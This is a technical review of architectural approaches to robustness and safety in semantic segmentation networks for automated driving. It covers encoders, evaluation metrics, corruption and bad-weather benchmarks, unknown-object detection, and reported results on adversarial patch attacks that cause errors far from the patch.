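# Architectural approaches to robustness and safety in semantic segmentation networks

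## How segmentation networks work and what safety requires of them

Semantic segmentation is the computer vision task of assigning one class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. Cars use the label map to find free road, people and other vehicles, robots use it to navigate, and hospitals use it to outline structures in medical scans. *Semantic Image Segmentation* (Csurka, Volpi and Chidlovskii, 2023) distinguishes the task from instance segmentation, which also separates individual objects of the same class. In a semantic label map, two people standing shoulder to shoulder form a single region marked "person".

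Almost every current segmentation system uses a neural network trained on hand-labelled photographs. When a vehicle brakes or steers based on the label map, one mislabelled region can lead to an injury, so good accuracy on an average photograph is not enough. The labels should stay stable when bad weather or an attacker alters the image. The confidence attached to a label should match how often labels with that confidence are correct, and the system should flag kinds of objects absent from training instead of labelling them as road. Engineers can try to build these properties into the network, or leave it unchanged and add a separate monitor. The choice depends partly on how the network computes its labels.

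### From image to label map

*Encoder-Decoder with Atrous Separable Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepLabv3+, an older network in which the standard parts are easy to tell apart. Suppose its input is a photograph from Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes whose images measure 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, according to *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024).

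The encoder, which comes first, is a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output and computes a weighted sum at every position. This produces a grid of features, which are numbers that respond to edges and textures in the early layers and to larger parts of the scene in the later ones. Some layers downsample the grid by moving their filters two positions at a time, which halves its width and height. In the usual setting of DeepLabv3+, the final grid is 16 times coarser than the image in each direction, so an image of 2.1 million pixels is reduced to 128 by 64 positions with 256 numbers at each. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high corresponds to about four positions.

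Designers accept that loss because finer grids require more computation. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a benchmark of everyday photographs, Chen and colleagues ran the same trained network with a factor of 8 instead of 16. Its mIoU (the main accuracy score, defined below) rose from 78.85% to 79.35%, while the computation nearly tripled, from 101 to 298 billion multiply-and-add operations.

A grey patch may belong to a road, a wall or a bus, and only its surroundings settle which. The context module gathers those surroundings. DeepLabv3+ runs several atrous convolutions side by side, which are convolutions with gaps between the sampled positions:

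y[i] = Σ x[i + r·k] · w[k], summed over the filter positions k

Here x is the input grid, w is the filter and r is the rate. A rate of 1 gives an ordinary convolution. At a rate of 2, a three-by-three filter spans five by five positions without extra computation. Another branch summarises the whole image.

The decoder then turns coarse features back into a detailed map. It enlarges them fourfold and joins them to features from an early encoder layer, where object borders are still sharp. Two convolutions refine the result, and a final layer computes one score per class at each position. A second fourfold enlargement restores the original size. Adding this decoder raised mIoU on PASCAL VOC from 77.21% to 78.85%.

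Every pixel now has a list of raw scores, called logits, one for each of the 19 classes that Cityscapes evaluates. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)), summed over all classes k

If there are only three classes, with logits of 4 for road, 2 for pavement and 1 for person, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The label map records the class with the highest probability, here road. Subtracting 3 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax keeps only the differences between the scores and discards their overall level. The probabilities also sum to one over the known classes, whatever the image contains. *Deep Semantic Segmentation for Automated Driving* (Siam, Elkerdawy and colleagues, 2017) points out that a kangaroo on the road therefore receives the label of some class from training.

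Most later designs vary this plan. It descends from *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014), which converted whole-image classifiers into networks that score every pixel. DeepLab, the family just described, is built around atrous convolution. PSPNet, from *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (2016), gathers context by summarising the features over grids of 1×1, 2×2, 3×3 and 6×6 regions. *SegFormer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the convolutional encoder with a transformer, which relates distant positions directly through a mechanism called attention, and pairs it with a very light decoder. Mask2Former, from *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (Cheng, Misra and colleagues, 2021), predicts a set of regions with one class each instead of classifying every pixel independently.

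### What the scores measure

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. Intersection over union works class by class:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For the class "person", TP is the number of person pixels that the network labelled correctly, FP is the number of other pixels that it labelled "person", and FN is the number of person pixels that it labelled as something else. Cityscapes adds up these counts over the whole test set before calculating IoU. The mean IoU over all classes (mIoU) gives "person" and "road" equal weight, regardless of how many pixels each covers. The false negative rate, FN / (TP + FN), is the share of a class's pixels that the network missed.

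Pixel accuracy overstates performance the most of these metrics. The journal version of *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016) reports 91.2% pixel accuracy and a mean IoU of 65.5% for its best network on a PASCAL VOC subset. A version truncated at an early layer still labelled 70.9% of pixels correctly but had a mean IoU of 9.2%, presumably because it labelled most of the background correctly and little else.

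A distant pedestrian measuring 20 by 50 pixels covers 1,000 pixels, or about 0.05% of a Cityscapes image, so a network that misses the person can still score 99.95% pixel accuracy. That error is much smaller than the disagreement between repeated annotations of the same image. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) reports that when 30 images were annotated twice, the two versions agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% when unclear regions were excluded.

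mIoU does only a little better. Imagine a test set with two pedestrians, a near one of 100,000 pixels and the distant one of 1,000, and a network that labels everything correctly except the distant one. The IoU for "person" is 100,000 / 101,000, or 99%, and the mean over 19 classes falls by about 0.05 percentage points. Counted by people, the network missed half of them. Cordts and colleagues proposed an instance-weighted IoU for this reason. It multiplies each true positive and false negative pixel by the average object size in the class divided by the size of the object in question. In the example both pedestrians then carry equal weight, and the score for "person" drops to 50%.

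The location of errors also matters, but none of these measures includes it. In *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021) compare images with five wrong pixels each and rank a cluster of them in the vehicle's path as the most dangerous.

Confidence needs a measure of its own. A network is calibrated if, among all pixels to which it gives a confidence of 90%, about 90% have the right label. Expected calibration error sorts the pixels into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

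ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|, summed over the bins b

where n(b) is the number of pixels in a bin and N the total. If 700 of 1,000 pixels with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, that bin contributes a gap of 0.2. Because the average again runs over pixels, well-calibrated road and sky can conceal overconfident errors on small objects.

Methods for detecting unknown objects give each pixel an anomaly score and flag the pixels that score above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and recall is the share of unknown-object pixels that are flagged. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Random scores give an average precision equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is often very small. The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of ordinary pixels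 flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown-object pixels. On a full Cityscapes image, an FPR95 of 1% amounts to some 20,000 falsely flagged pixels, twenty times the area of the distant pedestrian.

These measures can rate the same method very differently. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compares methods on a road-obstacle benchmark, where one listed as LR has the second-best average precision, 83.7%, but an FPR95 of 100%. To reach 95% recall, its threshold has to be so low that it flags every ordinary pixel as an obstacle. Yet LR also has the best object-level score in that comparison, a mean F1 of 72.6%. This score accounts for both missed objects and false detections, counting connected regions instead of pixels. Shoeb and colleagues favour reporting object-level scores too, since pixel counts can hide small obstacles.

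### Five kinds of failure and the benchmarks for them

Corrupted input is an image degraded unintentionally, for example by noise, blur, raindrops or heavy compression. Domain shift is a difference between training and operating conditions, such as another country, or night instead of day, and it can occur in sharp images. Even modest differences can affect a network's score. A network that Cordts and colleagues trained on 500 Cityscapes images scored 4.5 points higher on pictures from cold, typically cloudy days than on the whole test set, and 0.9 points lower on warm, sunny ones.

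An unknown object is one outside the training classes, such as a sofa that has fallen off a lorry. A network can be immune to noise and still label the sofa as road. An adversarial input contains a change, limited in size or area, that someone designed to cause errors. Tests for corruption usually average results over sampled conditions, whereas tests for attacks search for the worst case within the limit. A hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in memory, alters a weight or an intermediate value but not the image, so the network no longer computes the function its developers tested.

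Real scenes mix these categories. Heavy snow, for example, degrades the image, changes the look of the road and may partly bury an object that appears in no training image. Terminology also varies. Shoeb and colleagues reserve "anomaly" for an unusual member of a known class, such as an odd vehicle, while in many benchmarks it means an unknown object.

| Benchmark | Contents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
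| Cityscapes | 5,000 finely labelled street scenes, without heavy rain or snow | Accuracy in familiar conditions |
| Cityscapes-C | Cityscapes images with artificial noise, blur, weather and compression | Corrupted input |
| ACDC | Real road scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness | Domain shift in weather and light |
| IDD | Road scenes from India | Domain shift in place and traffic |
| Fishyscapes | Street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, and real photographs of small road hazards | Unknown objects |
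| SegmentMeIfYouCan | 100 test images with anomalies anywhere in the scene, and 327 with obstacles on the road | Unknown objects |

Results on unknown objects need the most careful interpretation. Shoeb and colleagues left the pasted part of Fishyscapes out of their comparison because many methods train on pasted objects, so a good score may reflect sensitivity to pasting. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan uses real photographs, but it contains only 31 distinct obstacles. It also includes night and snow, so a low score can result from domain shift as easily as from the objects. None of the six was designed to test attacks or hardware faults, which researchers usually study by altering images from an ordinary dataset or injecting errors into a running network.

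### Built-in, post-hoc or separate

Protection against these failures can come from three places. One is a built-in property of the segmentation network, which comes from the network's structure or from layers trained as part of it. Examples include an output layer trained to indicate uncertainty and a layer with a mathematical limit on how much its output can change in response to a small change in input.

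A post-hoc score estimates uncertainty from a network's outputs or features without changing the network. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) describes several. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, where a low value indicates uncertainty. Another is the largest logit, which retains the overall level that softmax discards. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 1, −1 and −2, but the largest logit is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. Such scores require neither the network's parameters nor its training data, which helps a carmaker that buys its perception software from a supplier.

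A separate detector is a second model or monitor that checks the segmentation network's input or output. Its output may be less detailed than the network's. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests monitors that flag images containing any anomaly, without locating it. The DetSeg method in *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty* instead detects all objects in the scene and then suppresses those of known classes, leaving only the unknown ones.

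The borders between the three categories are not sharp. One way to classify a method is to imagine removing it. If the label map changes or the network needs retraining, the property was built in. If the label map stays the same, the method was a separate detector if it used a second model and a post-hoc score if it didn't. Several common methods are hard to classify even with this test. In outlier exposure, developers train the network further on images with foreign objects and then often compute an ordinary post-hoc score, but from the retrained network. ReAct, another method that Zhao and colleagues review, needs no retraining, but it clips unusually large values inside the network, which can lower accuracy on known classes. An anomaly detector may also be a small extra branch on the segmentation network's own encoder, or a second model that starts from the same pretrained encoder, so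 its separateness is a matter of degree.

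## Encoders, pretraining and training recipes

The encoder contains nearly all the learned parameters in a modern segmentation network. In SegFormer-B5, the largest network that Xie and colleagues built, it has 81.4 million of the 84.7 million, and the decoder relies almost entirely on the features it produces. If a safety property can come from the network's structure at all, the encoder is the natural place to look for it.

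Encoders are hard to compare, partly because developers rarely train one from scratch. They usually start with an encoder already trained on general photographs (pretraining), then train the whole network further on labelled street scenes (fine-tuning). The photographs often come from ImageNet, which has one version with about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories and a larger one with about 14 million images in some 21,000 categories. Developers who replace an old encoder with a new one tend to change its size, pretraining and training settings as well as its structure, and any of these changes could explain why the new network performs better in fog.

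### How convolution and attention gather information

Convolutional filters are small, typically three by three positions, so information from distant positions reaches a feature only through several layers. After two layers a feature depends on a window of five by five positions, and after three, seven by seven. Downsampling and atrous convolution extend this window, but only to a limited extent. Xie and colleagues mapped which image pixels influence the features at a given point, averaging over 100 Cityscapes images, and found that the influential region in DeepLabv3+ stays fairly small even in the deepest stage of the encoder.

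An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from the features at each position i: a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). Its output is a weighted average of the values at all positions:

out(i) = Σ a(i,j) · v(j), summed over all positions j

a(i,j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m) / √d), summed over all positions m

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. The weight a(i,j) is large when the query at i matches the key at j, however far apart the two positions are. The encoder can therefore use features from clearly visible road on the other side of the image when it represents a patch of road half hidden by spray. The attention weights also change with the image, whereas a convolutional filter's weights are fixed after training.

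Comparing every position in a large image with every other takes a lot of computation. SegFormer divides an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 65,536 positions, which makes about 4.3 billion pairs. In its first stage it therefore merges keys and values in groups of 64, which leaves about 67 million pairs, and it merges less as the grid becomes coarser. The attention weights concentrate on nearby positions in the early stages, much as in a convolution, and spread across the scene in the last stage.

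One reason attention should help against noise is that it can average over far more positions than a nine-position filter. If the noise at different pixels is independent, an equal average over n positions reduces its standard deviation by a factor of √n. This argument does not fully hold, because the attention weights are computed from the noisy features themselves, and fog affects neighbouring pixels together rather than independently.

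Another explanation is that encoders may differ in how much they rely on texture. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, cite earlier experiments in which image classifiers relied more on local texture than on an object's overall shape. Noise, snow, frost and strong compression destroy texture, while blur and changes of brightness leave more of it intact. An encoder that takes in an object's whole outline might rely more on shape. Kamann and Rother only speculate that convolutional encoders differ in this way, and the idea is still a hypothesis for attention-based encoders too.

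The two families also overlap, since SegFormer owes part of its stability to convolutions. Standard vision transformers add a location code to each position, and developers have to stretch those codes when the image size changes. In SegFormer, Xie and colleagues replaced the codes with small convolutions inside the transformer. Going from windows of 768 by 768 pixels to whole Cityscapes images lowered mIoU by 3.3 points with location codes and by 0.7 points with the convolutions.

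### Corruption benchmarks, 2019 to 2021

Kamann and Rother trained DeepLabv3+ on clean images with six convolutional encoders, from the lightweight MobileNet-V2 to the much larger Xception-71. They tested the networks on almost 400,000 corrupted images generated from Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC 2012 and ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes with 150 classes. They used 19 types of corruption, most at five levels of severity.

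Noise lowered accuracy the most. Under Gaussian noise, Xception-71 fell from 78.6% mIoU on clean Cityscapes images to 14.9%, even though that average excludes the two most severe levels. But Gaussian noise is evenly spread, while real camera noise is stronger in dark regions. When Kamann and Rother imitated that pattern, the same network scored 50.2%. Blur simulated from actual lens designs lowered most networks' mIoU by only about two points, but mIoU barely reflects the errors Kamann and Rother reported. These increased mainly on distant objects, where the networks overlooked people or labelled them as riders.

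To separate robustness from general accuracy, Kamann and Rother used two ratios. Corruption degradation divides a network's error by that of a reference network:

CD = Σ (1 − mIoU of the network) / Σ (1 − mIoU of the reference), summed over severities

Relative corruption degradation first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it compares only the error that the corruption added. Under Gaussian noise, with MobileNet-V2 as the reference, Xception-71 has a corruption degradation of 0.851 / 0.936, or 91%. Its relative corruption degradation is 0.637 / 0.656, or 97%, because most of its advantage over MobileNet-V2 was already present on clean images.

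Across all corruptions, the relative figure generally improved with clean accuracy within the DeepLabv3+ family but got slightly worse with it among the other networks in the benchmark. GSCNN, which has a separate branch for object outlines, had the best clean score, 80.9%, and was the best by far under changes of brightness and saturation, but it scored 2.6% under impulse noise. This type of noise replaces random pixels with black or white ones.

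The Dense Prediction Cell is a context module that an automated search selected for its accuracy on clean images. In Xception-71, replacing the standard module with it raised the clean score from 78.6% to 78.8%, but lowered the score from 14.9% to 7.3% under Gaussian noise and from 40.2% to 32.0% under strong JPEG compression. Kamann and Rother conclude that the search had overfitted to clean data. The effect also appeared on PASCAL VOC but almost vanished on ADE20K, where all the networks were much less accurate to begin with.

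The effects of other changes to the same network were just as hard to predict from its clean score. Adding a branch that averages features over the whole image left the clean score at 78.6% but reduced the score under Gaussian noise to 9.7%. On PASCAL VOC, however, the same branch improved robustness for every encoder.

Two years later, Xie and colleagues tested SegFormer-B5 on 16 of these corruptions and compared its scores with those already published. The table shows mIoU (%) on Cityscapes, averaged over the four corruptions in each group.

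| Network | Clean | Blur | Noise | Digital | Weather | Mean of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 49.2 | 9.2 | 39.5 | 29.3 | 31.8 |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 55.1 | 20.1 | 48.2 | 34.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6 | 59.4 | 21.6 | 53.5 | 38.4 | 43.2 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 54.8 | 9.9 | 55.1 | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 82.4 | 67.9 | 61.6 | 74.4 | 59.4 | 65.8 |

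SegFormer-B5 kept about 80% of its clean score, against 51% for DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101. Its lead was largest under noise and smallest under blur, as expected under both the averaging and the texture explanations. But artificial snow still halved its score, to 40.7%.

The comparison in the table is also less direct than it looks. Xie and colleagues copied the older scores instead of retraining those networks. They trained SegFormer on crops of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while Kamann and Rother had used 513 by 513 and reported that their hardware could not handle the larger crops needed to reproduce the original DeepLabv3+ results. Elsewhere, Xie and colleagues list DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 at 80.9% on clean Cityscapes images, almost four points above the version in the table. Some of SegFormer's lead may therefore come from training. But its encoder was pretrained only on the smaller ImageNet,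 so a larger pretraining dataset cannot explain the lead.

### Real weather, other countries and confidence

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on natural changes in driving scenes rather than artificial corruptions, and measured confidence as well as accuracy. The study took networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on other Cityscapes images, on Indian roads (IDD) and on fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC), always with the 19 Cityscapes classes. The older networks used ResNet encoders. The newer ones were the transformers SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer, plus ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with changes borrowed from transformers.

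All the newer networks held their accuracy better, and their lead grew as the shift became stronger. The figures below, in per cent, come from a supplementary comparison in the same study, which uses a ResNet-50 variant called BiT.

| Network | mIoU Cityscapes | mIoU IDD | mIoU ACDC | Calibration error Cityscapes | Calibration error ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT) | 76.4 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 0.7 | 19.5 |
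| ConvNeXt-B | 80.4 | 64.1 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 19.0 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 0.8 | 18.6 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 1.9 | 21.4 |

Segmenter and the ResNet perform about equally on Cityscapes, but Segmenter leads by almost 16 points in bad weather. This gap is a stronger argument for testing under shifted conditions than any corruption benchmark, because it was measured on real images and an ordinary comparison would not have shown it.

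The calibration columns are much less encouraging. De Jorge and colleagues report that calibration error rose by a factor of about 40 from Cityscapes to ACDC for every model, but they calculate this from the Cityscapes error of the best-calibrated model. Relative to each network's own Cityscapes error, the increase for the networks in the table is a factor of 11 to 29. SegFormer-B5 has the smallest factor only because it starts with the largest error. The absolute error matters more for safety, and in bad weather the average gap between confidence and accuracy is around 20 percentage points for all four networks. ConvNeXt-B labels ACDC far more accurately than the ResNet but is no better calibrated. Recalibrating the networks on Cityscapes images reduced the error but left it much higher on the other two datasets.

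De Jorge and colleagues also tested how well the networks rank predictions by confidence, with wrong labels getting lower values than right ones. The ResNets did this better on Cityscapes, and the newer networks did it better on ACDC. The newer networks' advantage is more useful because errors are frequent in the bad weather that ACDC covers.

In their last test, De Jorge and colleagues used the average confidence of a whole image to detect unfamiliar conditions. The score was the probability that a random Cityscapes image receives a higher average confidence than a random image from IDD or ACDC. More accurate networks tended to score lower, and the small ResNet-18 scored highest. They describe this as a trade-off between robustness and uncertainty, but it follows partly from how the test is scored. High confidence in fog is more justified when a network labels foggy roads correctly, yet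 the score penalises it. The calibration results are better evidence of a problem because they compare confidence with accuracy.

The networks in the same study differed much less on unknown objects. Their scores on individual pixels of classes missing from Cityscapes, such as autorickshaws and bridges, ranged from roughly 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 for unfamiliar conditions.

### Encoders pretrained on very large image collections

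Around the same time, general-purpose encoders trained on far more images than ImageNet's smaller version contains became available. One is DINOv2, a vision transformer (ViT) trained by self-supervision, which takes its training signal from the images themselves and needs no human labels. Developers call such an encoder a foundation model backbone.

The BRAVO challenge of 2024 put such encoders to the test. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe nearly 100 submissions. In the main track, teams could fine-tune only on Cityscapes. The test images included ACDC, the real anomalies of SegmentMeIfYouCan, and Cityscapes scenes with artificial raindrops, lens flare, foreign objects or replaced road surfaces. The organisers combined accuracy and the quality of confidence into a semantic score, computed another score for unknown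 objects, and ranked entries by the harmonic mean of the two:

BRAVO index = 2 · S · U / (S + U)

where S is the semantic score and U the score for unknown objects. This punishes imbalance. A network with 70.6 for S and 24.2 for U gets an index of 36.0, well below their ordinary average of 47.4.

A team from Eindhoven University of Technology won with DINOv2 and a simple decoder, a single linear layer that converts the features of each image patch into class scores. The network then enlarges the result to full size. The entry reached an index of 77.9, compared with 61.2 for the next team and 47.1 for SegFormer-B5, which the organisers included as a baseline.

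The simple decoder beat more elaborate ones overall, but not on every measure. The Eindhoven team also tried the Mask2Former decoder on the largest DINOv2 encoder. Mask2Former labelled slightly more accurately than the linear layer (78.2% mIoU against 77.6%) and detected unknown objects better (92.1 against 83.4). It scored lower on the combined index (64.5 against 76.1) because its confidence separated correct from incorrect labels poorly. The team used that confidence without adjustment, so a better way of computing it might change the ranking.

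Patch size involved a similar trade-off. Using patches of 8 by 8 pixels instead of 16 by 16 improved the score for unknown objects from 84.8 to 88.1 but slightly worsened the semantic score. The Eindhoven team attributes the improvement to smaller patches letting the network separate an object from its surroundings more finely.

One result conflicts with the evidence that calibration is poor under shift. Without any recalibration, all the Eindhoven networks with a linear decoder had calibration errors between 1.7 and 2.5 points, averaged over five subsets, one of which was ACDC. Even if the whole error came from ACDC, and the subsets counted equally, the error on ACDC would be about 12 points at most, well below the 19 to 21 in the de Jorge comparison. DINOv2 can't be the cause of the low errors, since a network with ordinary ImageNet pretraining had an error of 1.7 points while labelling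 far less accurately. The team had no explanation and called for further study. Until someone finds one, it is too early to treat severe overconfidence in bad weather as a fixed property of modern encoders.

Across the submissions, Vu and colleagues found no correlation between the semantic score and the score for unknown objects (r = −0.05). Submissions that did well in ACDC fog also did well in its rain and snow, with correlations above 0.9, but results in these conditions were unrelated to results on SegmentMeIfYouCan.

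### Broader benchmarks since 2025

The work so far has concentrated on street scenes. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tested 76 trained segmentation networks across four datasets. It scored each network by its worst result over 15 types of corruption at medium severity, which suits a safety question better than an average. Networks with transformer encoders did significantly better on this measure and slightly better on clean images. Size mattered less than expected from work on image classification. Even the best networks lost much of their accuracy, and strong adversarial perturbations defeated almost all of them.

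The researchers also found that results on artificial corruptions correlate strongly with results on real bad weather. The older benchmarks are therefore more informative about real-world robustness than their unrealistic noise suggests.

The contrast between transformers and convolutions is less certain. The study names InternImage as a network that combines decent clean accuracy with robustness and lists it among the transformer encoders, but InternImage uses deformable convolutions, whose sampling positions shift with the image content. In the study's parallel test of object detectors, the exception to the transformers' lead was also a convolutional encoder, ConvNeXt-B. The stronger encoders' advantage may come more from modern design in general than from attention.

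In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) used image-generating models to change the colour or material of an object in a real photograph, or the weather or style of the whole picture. They kept every outline in place so that the original labels still applied. In a further set, they shrank or moved objects. They tested 13 networks, including open-vocabulary models, which accept class names as text and have usually learned from very large collections of images and captions.

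Editing material lowered accuracy more than editing weather. On the version built from PASCAL VOC, the average mIoU of the 13 networks fell from 83.2% to 60.0% with edited material and to 79.6% with edited weather. Across all four changes of appearance, the older convolutional networks kept 81% to 86% of their accuracy, closed-set transformers kept 87% to 91%, and open-vocabulary models kept 90% to 94%.

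The results were different for geometric changes. The convolutional networks kept 95% to 97% of their accuracy when objects shrank or moved, so other models had little room to do better. Yin and colleagues conclude that open-vocabulary models are no more robust to such changes than closed-set ones, despite stronger encoders and much more training data. Large-scale pretraining seems to help networks handle unusual colours more than unusual positions.

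These numbers probably understate the damage. For the appearance edits, Yin and colleagues selected photographs with one large object and little occlusion, so the benchmark doesn't cover cases like a distant pedestrian in an unfamiliar raincoat. They also excluded regions where a reference network's loss was more than double its usual value for the class. This filter is meant to catch botched edits, but it will also discard some genuine failures.

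### How much of the gain is architecture?

A few comparisons in these studies change one factor while keeping others fixed. The ACDC figures come from de Jorge and colleagues, and the BRAVO figures are averages over that challenge's subsets, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

| Change | Held constant | mIoU before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B | Smaller ImageNet as pretraining data | 47.5 to 58.8 (ACDC) |
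| Smaller to larger ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B structure | 58.8 to 60.6 (ACDC) |
| Smaller to larger ImageNet | ResNet-50 structure | 47.5 to 46.7 (ACDC) |
| 80,000 to 160,000 training steps | SegFormer-B5 structure | 57.0 to 59.4 (ACDC) |
| Smaller ImageNet to DINOv2 | ViT-S structure, linear decoder | 44.9 to 66.5 (BRAVO) |
| ViT-S to ViT-L | DINOv2 pretraining, linear decoder | 66.5 to 75.9 (BRAVO) |

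Replacing ImageNet pretraining with DINOv2 in an otherwise identical small transformer raised accuracy by almost 22 points, the largest effect in the table, and nearly doubled the average precision for unknown objects, from 30.0% to 58.9%. DINOv2 used both a larger collection of images and a self-supervised method, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. De Jorge and colleagues concluded from their own comparisons that pretraining data matters little next to architecture, which holds for the choice between two versions of ImageNet but not for pretraining as a whole.

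Pretraining data alone doesn't explain the difference in robustness between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B. Both encoders were pretrained on the same ImageNet images, but the newer ConvNeXt-B was 11 points better in bad weather. Attention can't explain the gap, since neither network uses it. ConvNeXt-B is also considerably larger, and de Jorge and colleagues used each model's original training recipe to show it at its best, so the gap reflects the combined effect of structure, size and training.

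Yin and colleagues provide a rougher check with the type of encoder held fixed, since four of their networks are listed with the same type of transformer encoder, Swin-B. Under changes of appearance on the PASCAL VOC version, two closed-set networks kept 88% and 89% of their accuracy, and two open-vocabulary networks kept 93% and 94%. The difference must come from the rest of the design or from the data, and the open-vocabulary networks were trained on far more data.

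Larger encoders help up to a point. In the BRAVO challenge, the index rose from 69.9 for the smallest DINOv2 encoder to 75.5 and 77.2 for the next two sizes, then fell to 76.1 for the largest. The largest encoder labelled more accurately but detected unknown objects slightly less well.

More labelled street scenes made surprisingly little difference. A second BRAVO track allowed teams to fine-tune on several driving datasets, and its best entry reached only 62.6, against 77.9 for the winner with Cityscapes alone. Different teams with different encoders entered the two tracks, so the gap alone is weak evidence about the effect of the extra data. One method, PixOOD, appeared in both tracks with nearly the same design. Adding images from the BDD100K driving dataset raised its semantic score from 46.1 to 52.3 but lowered its score for unknown objects from 83.5 to 72.7. The team also trained on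 smaller crops the second time, which may account for part of the change.

No study here gives several encoders of equal size each of several kinds of pretraining and then fine-tunes them all in the same way. On present evidence, a modern encoder with large-scale pretraining is the most reliable way to keep labels accurate in bad weather. The encoder can use attention but doesn't have to. Two networks with the same architecture can differ by 20 points in difficult conditions, so a system's safety documentation has to identify the pretrained weights and the training recipe as well as the architecture.

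## Context, multiple scales and adversarial inputs

Many of the encoders that are most robust to bad weather use information from large parts of the image at once. Context modules widen that area and raise accuracy on clean images. These long-range connections also let a disturbance in one part of the image change labels in another. Rain rarely causes such errors because its drops don't fall in a pattern chosen to cause them, but an attacker can search for such a pattern.

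### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a label is the set of image pixels that can affect it. Atrous convolution, also called dilated convolution, enlarges the receptive field quickly. Three layers of 3×3 filters with dilation rates of 1, 2 and 4 cover 15×15 positions, compared with 7×7 for ordinary filters. The coarsest level of PSPNet's pyramid pooling summarizes the entire image and feeds into every position, so every pixel can affect every label. Attention across the whole image has the same effect.

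A wide receptive field helps a network classify regions that can be identified only from their surroundings. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) compared networks that share a ResNet encoder but differ in how they gather context. On clean Cityscapes images, a plain fully convolutional network (FCN) reached 66% mIoU and PSPNet reached 73%.

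### Errors far from the disturbance

Nakka and Salzmann then measured how vulnerable this reach makes networks to attack. They changed only pixels of static classes, such as road and buildings, and tried to make the networks label vehicles and other moving objects as the nearest background class. In further runs, they kept the changes at least 50, 100 or 150 pixels away from any moving object. They used 150 Cityscapes images, reduced to 1,024 by 512 pixels, in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the area. The last four columns give the percentage of targeted pixels that received the intended wrong label.

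| Network | Source of context | Clean mIoU (%) | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Encoder only | 66 | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | Dilated convolution | 64 | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | Attention | 67 | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSANet | Learned links between all positions | 72 | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |
| PSPNet | Pyramid pooling | 73 | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |

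The attack stopped once it had changed the predicted labels of 90% of the targeted pixels, so 90 is the highest value possible. At a distance of 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width, PSPNet still mislabelled most of the targeted pixels, while the FCN mislabelled none.

Placing the same patch in the centre of every image gave similar results. When the patch covered 2.3% of the image, it changed 4% of all labels in the FCN, 11% in PSPNet and 60% in PSANet. At 9% of the image, the figures were 18%, 83% and 90%. The FCN's errors stayed close to the patch, while in the other networks they spread far beyond it.

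Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to such attacks. In their results, however, vulnerability follows how far a network draws context more closely than it follows accuracy. DANet is only one point more accurate than the FCN but far more vulnerable to attacks from a distance. The type of context module may also matter. A patch covering 1% of the image can shift a plain average by only 1% of the change in the patch's own features, whereas learned weights can give a small region a large influence. As expected, PSANet, which learns its weights, lost 37% of its labels to a patch of that size, while PSPNet, which uses plain averages, lost only 3%. But DANet, which also learns its weights, lost only 4%.

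### Early evidence for robust architectures

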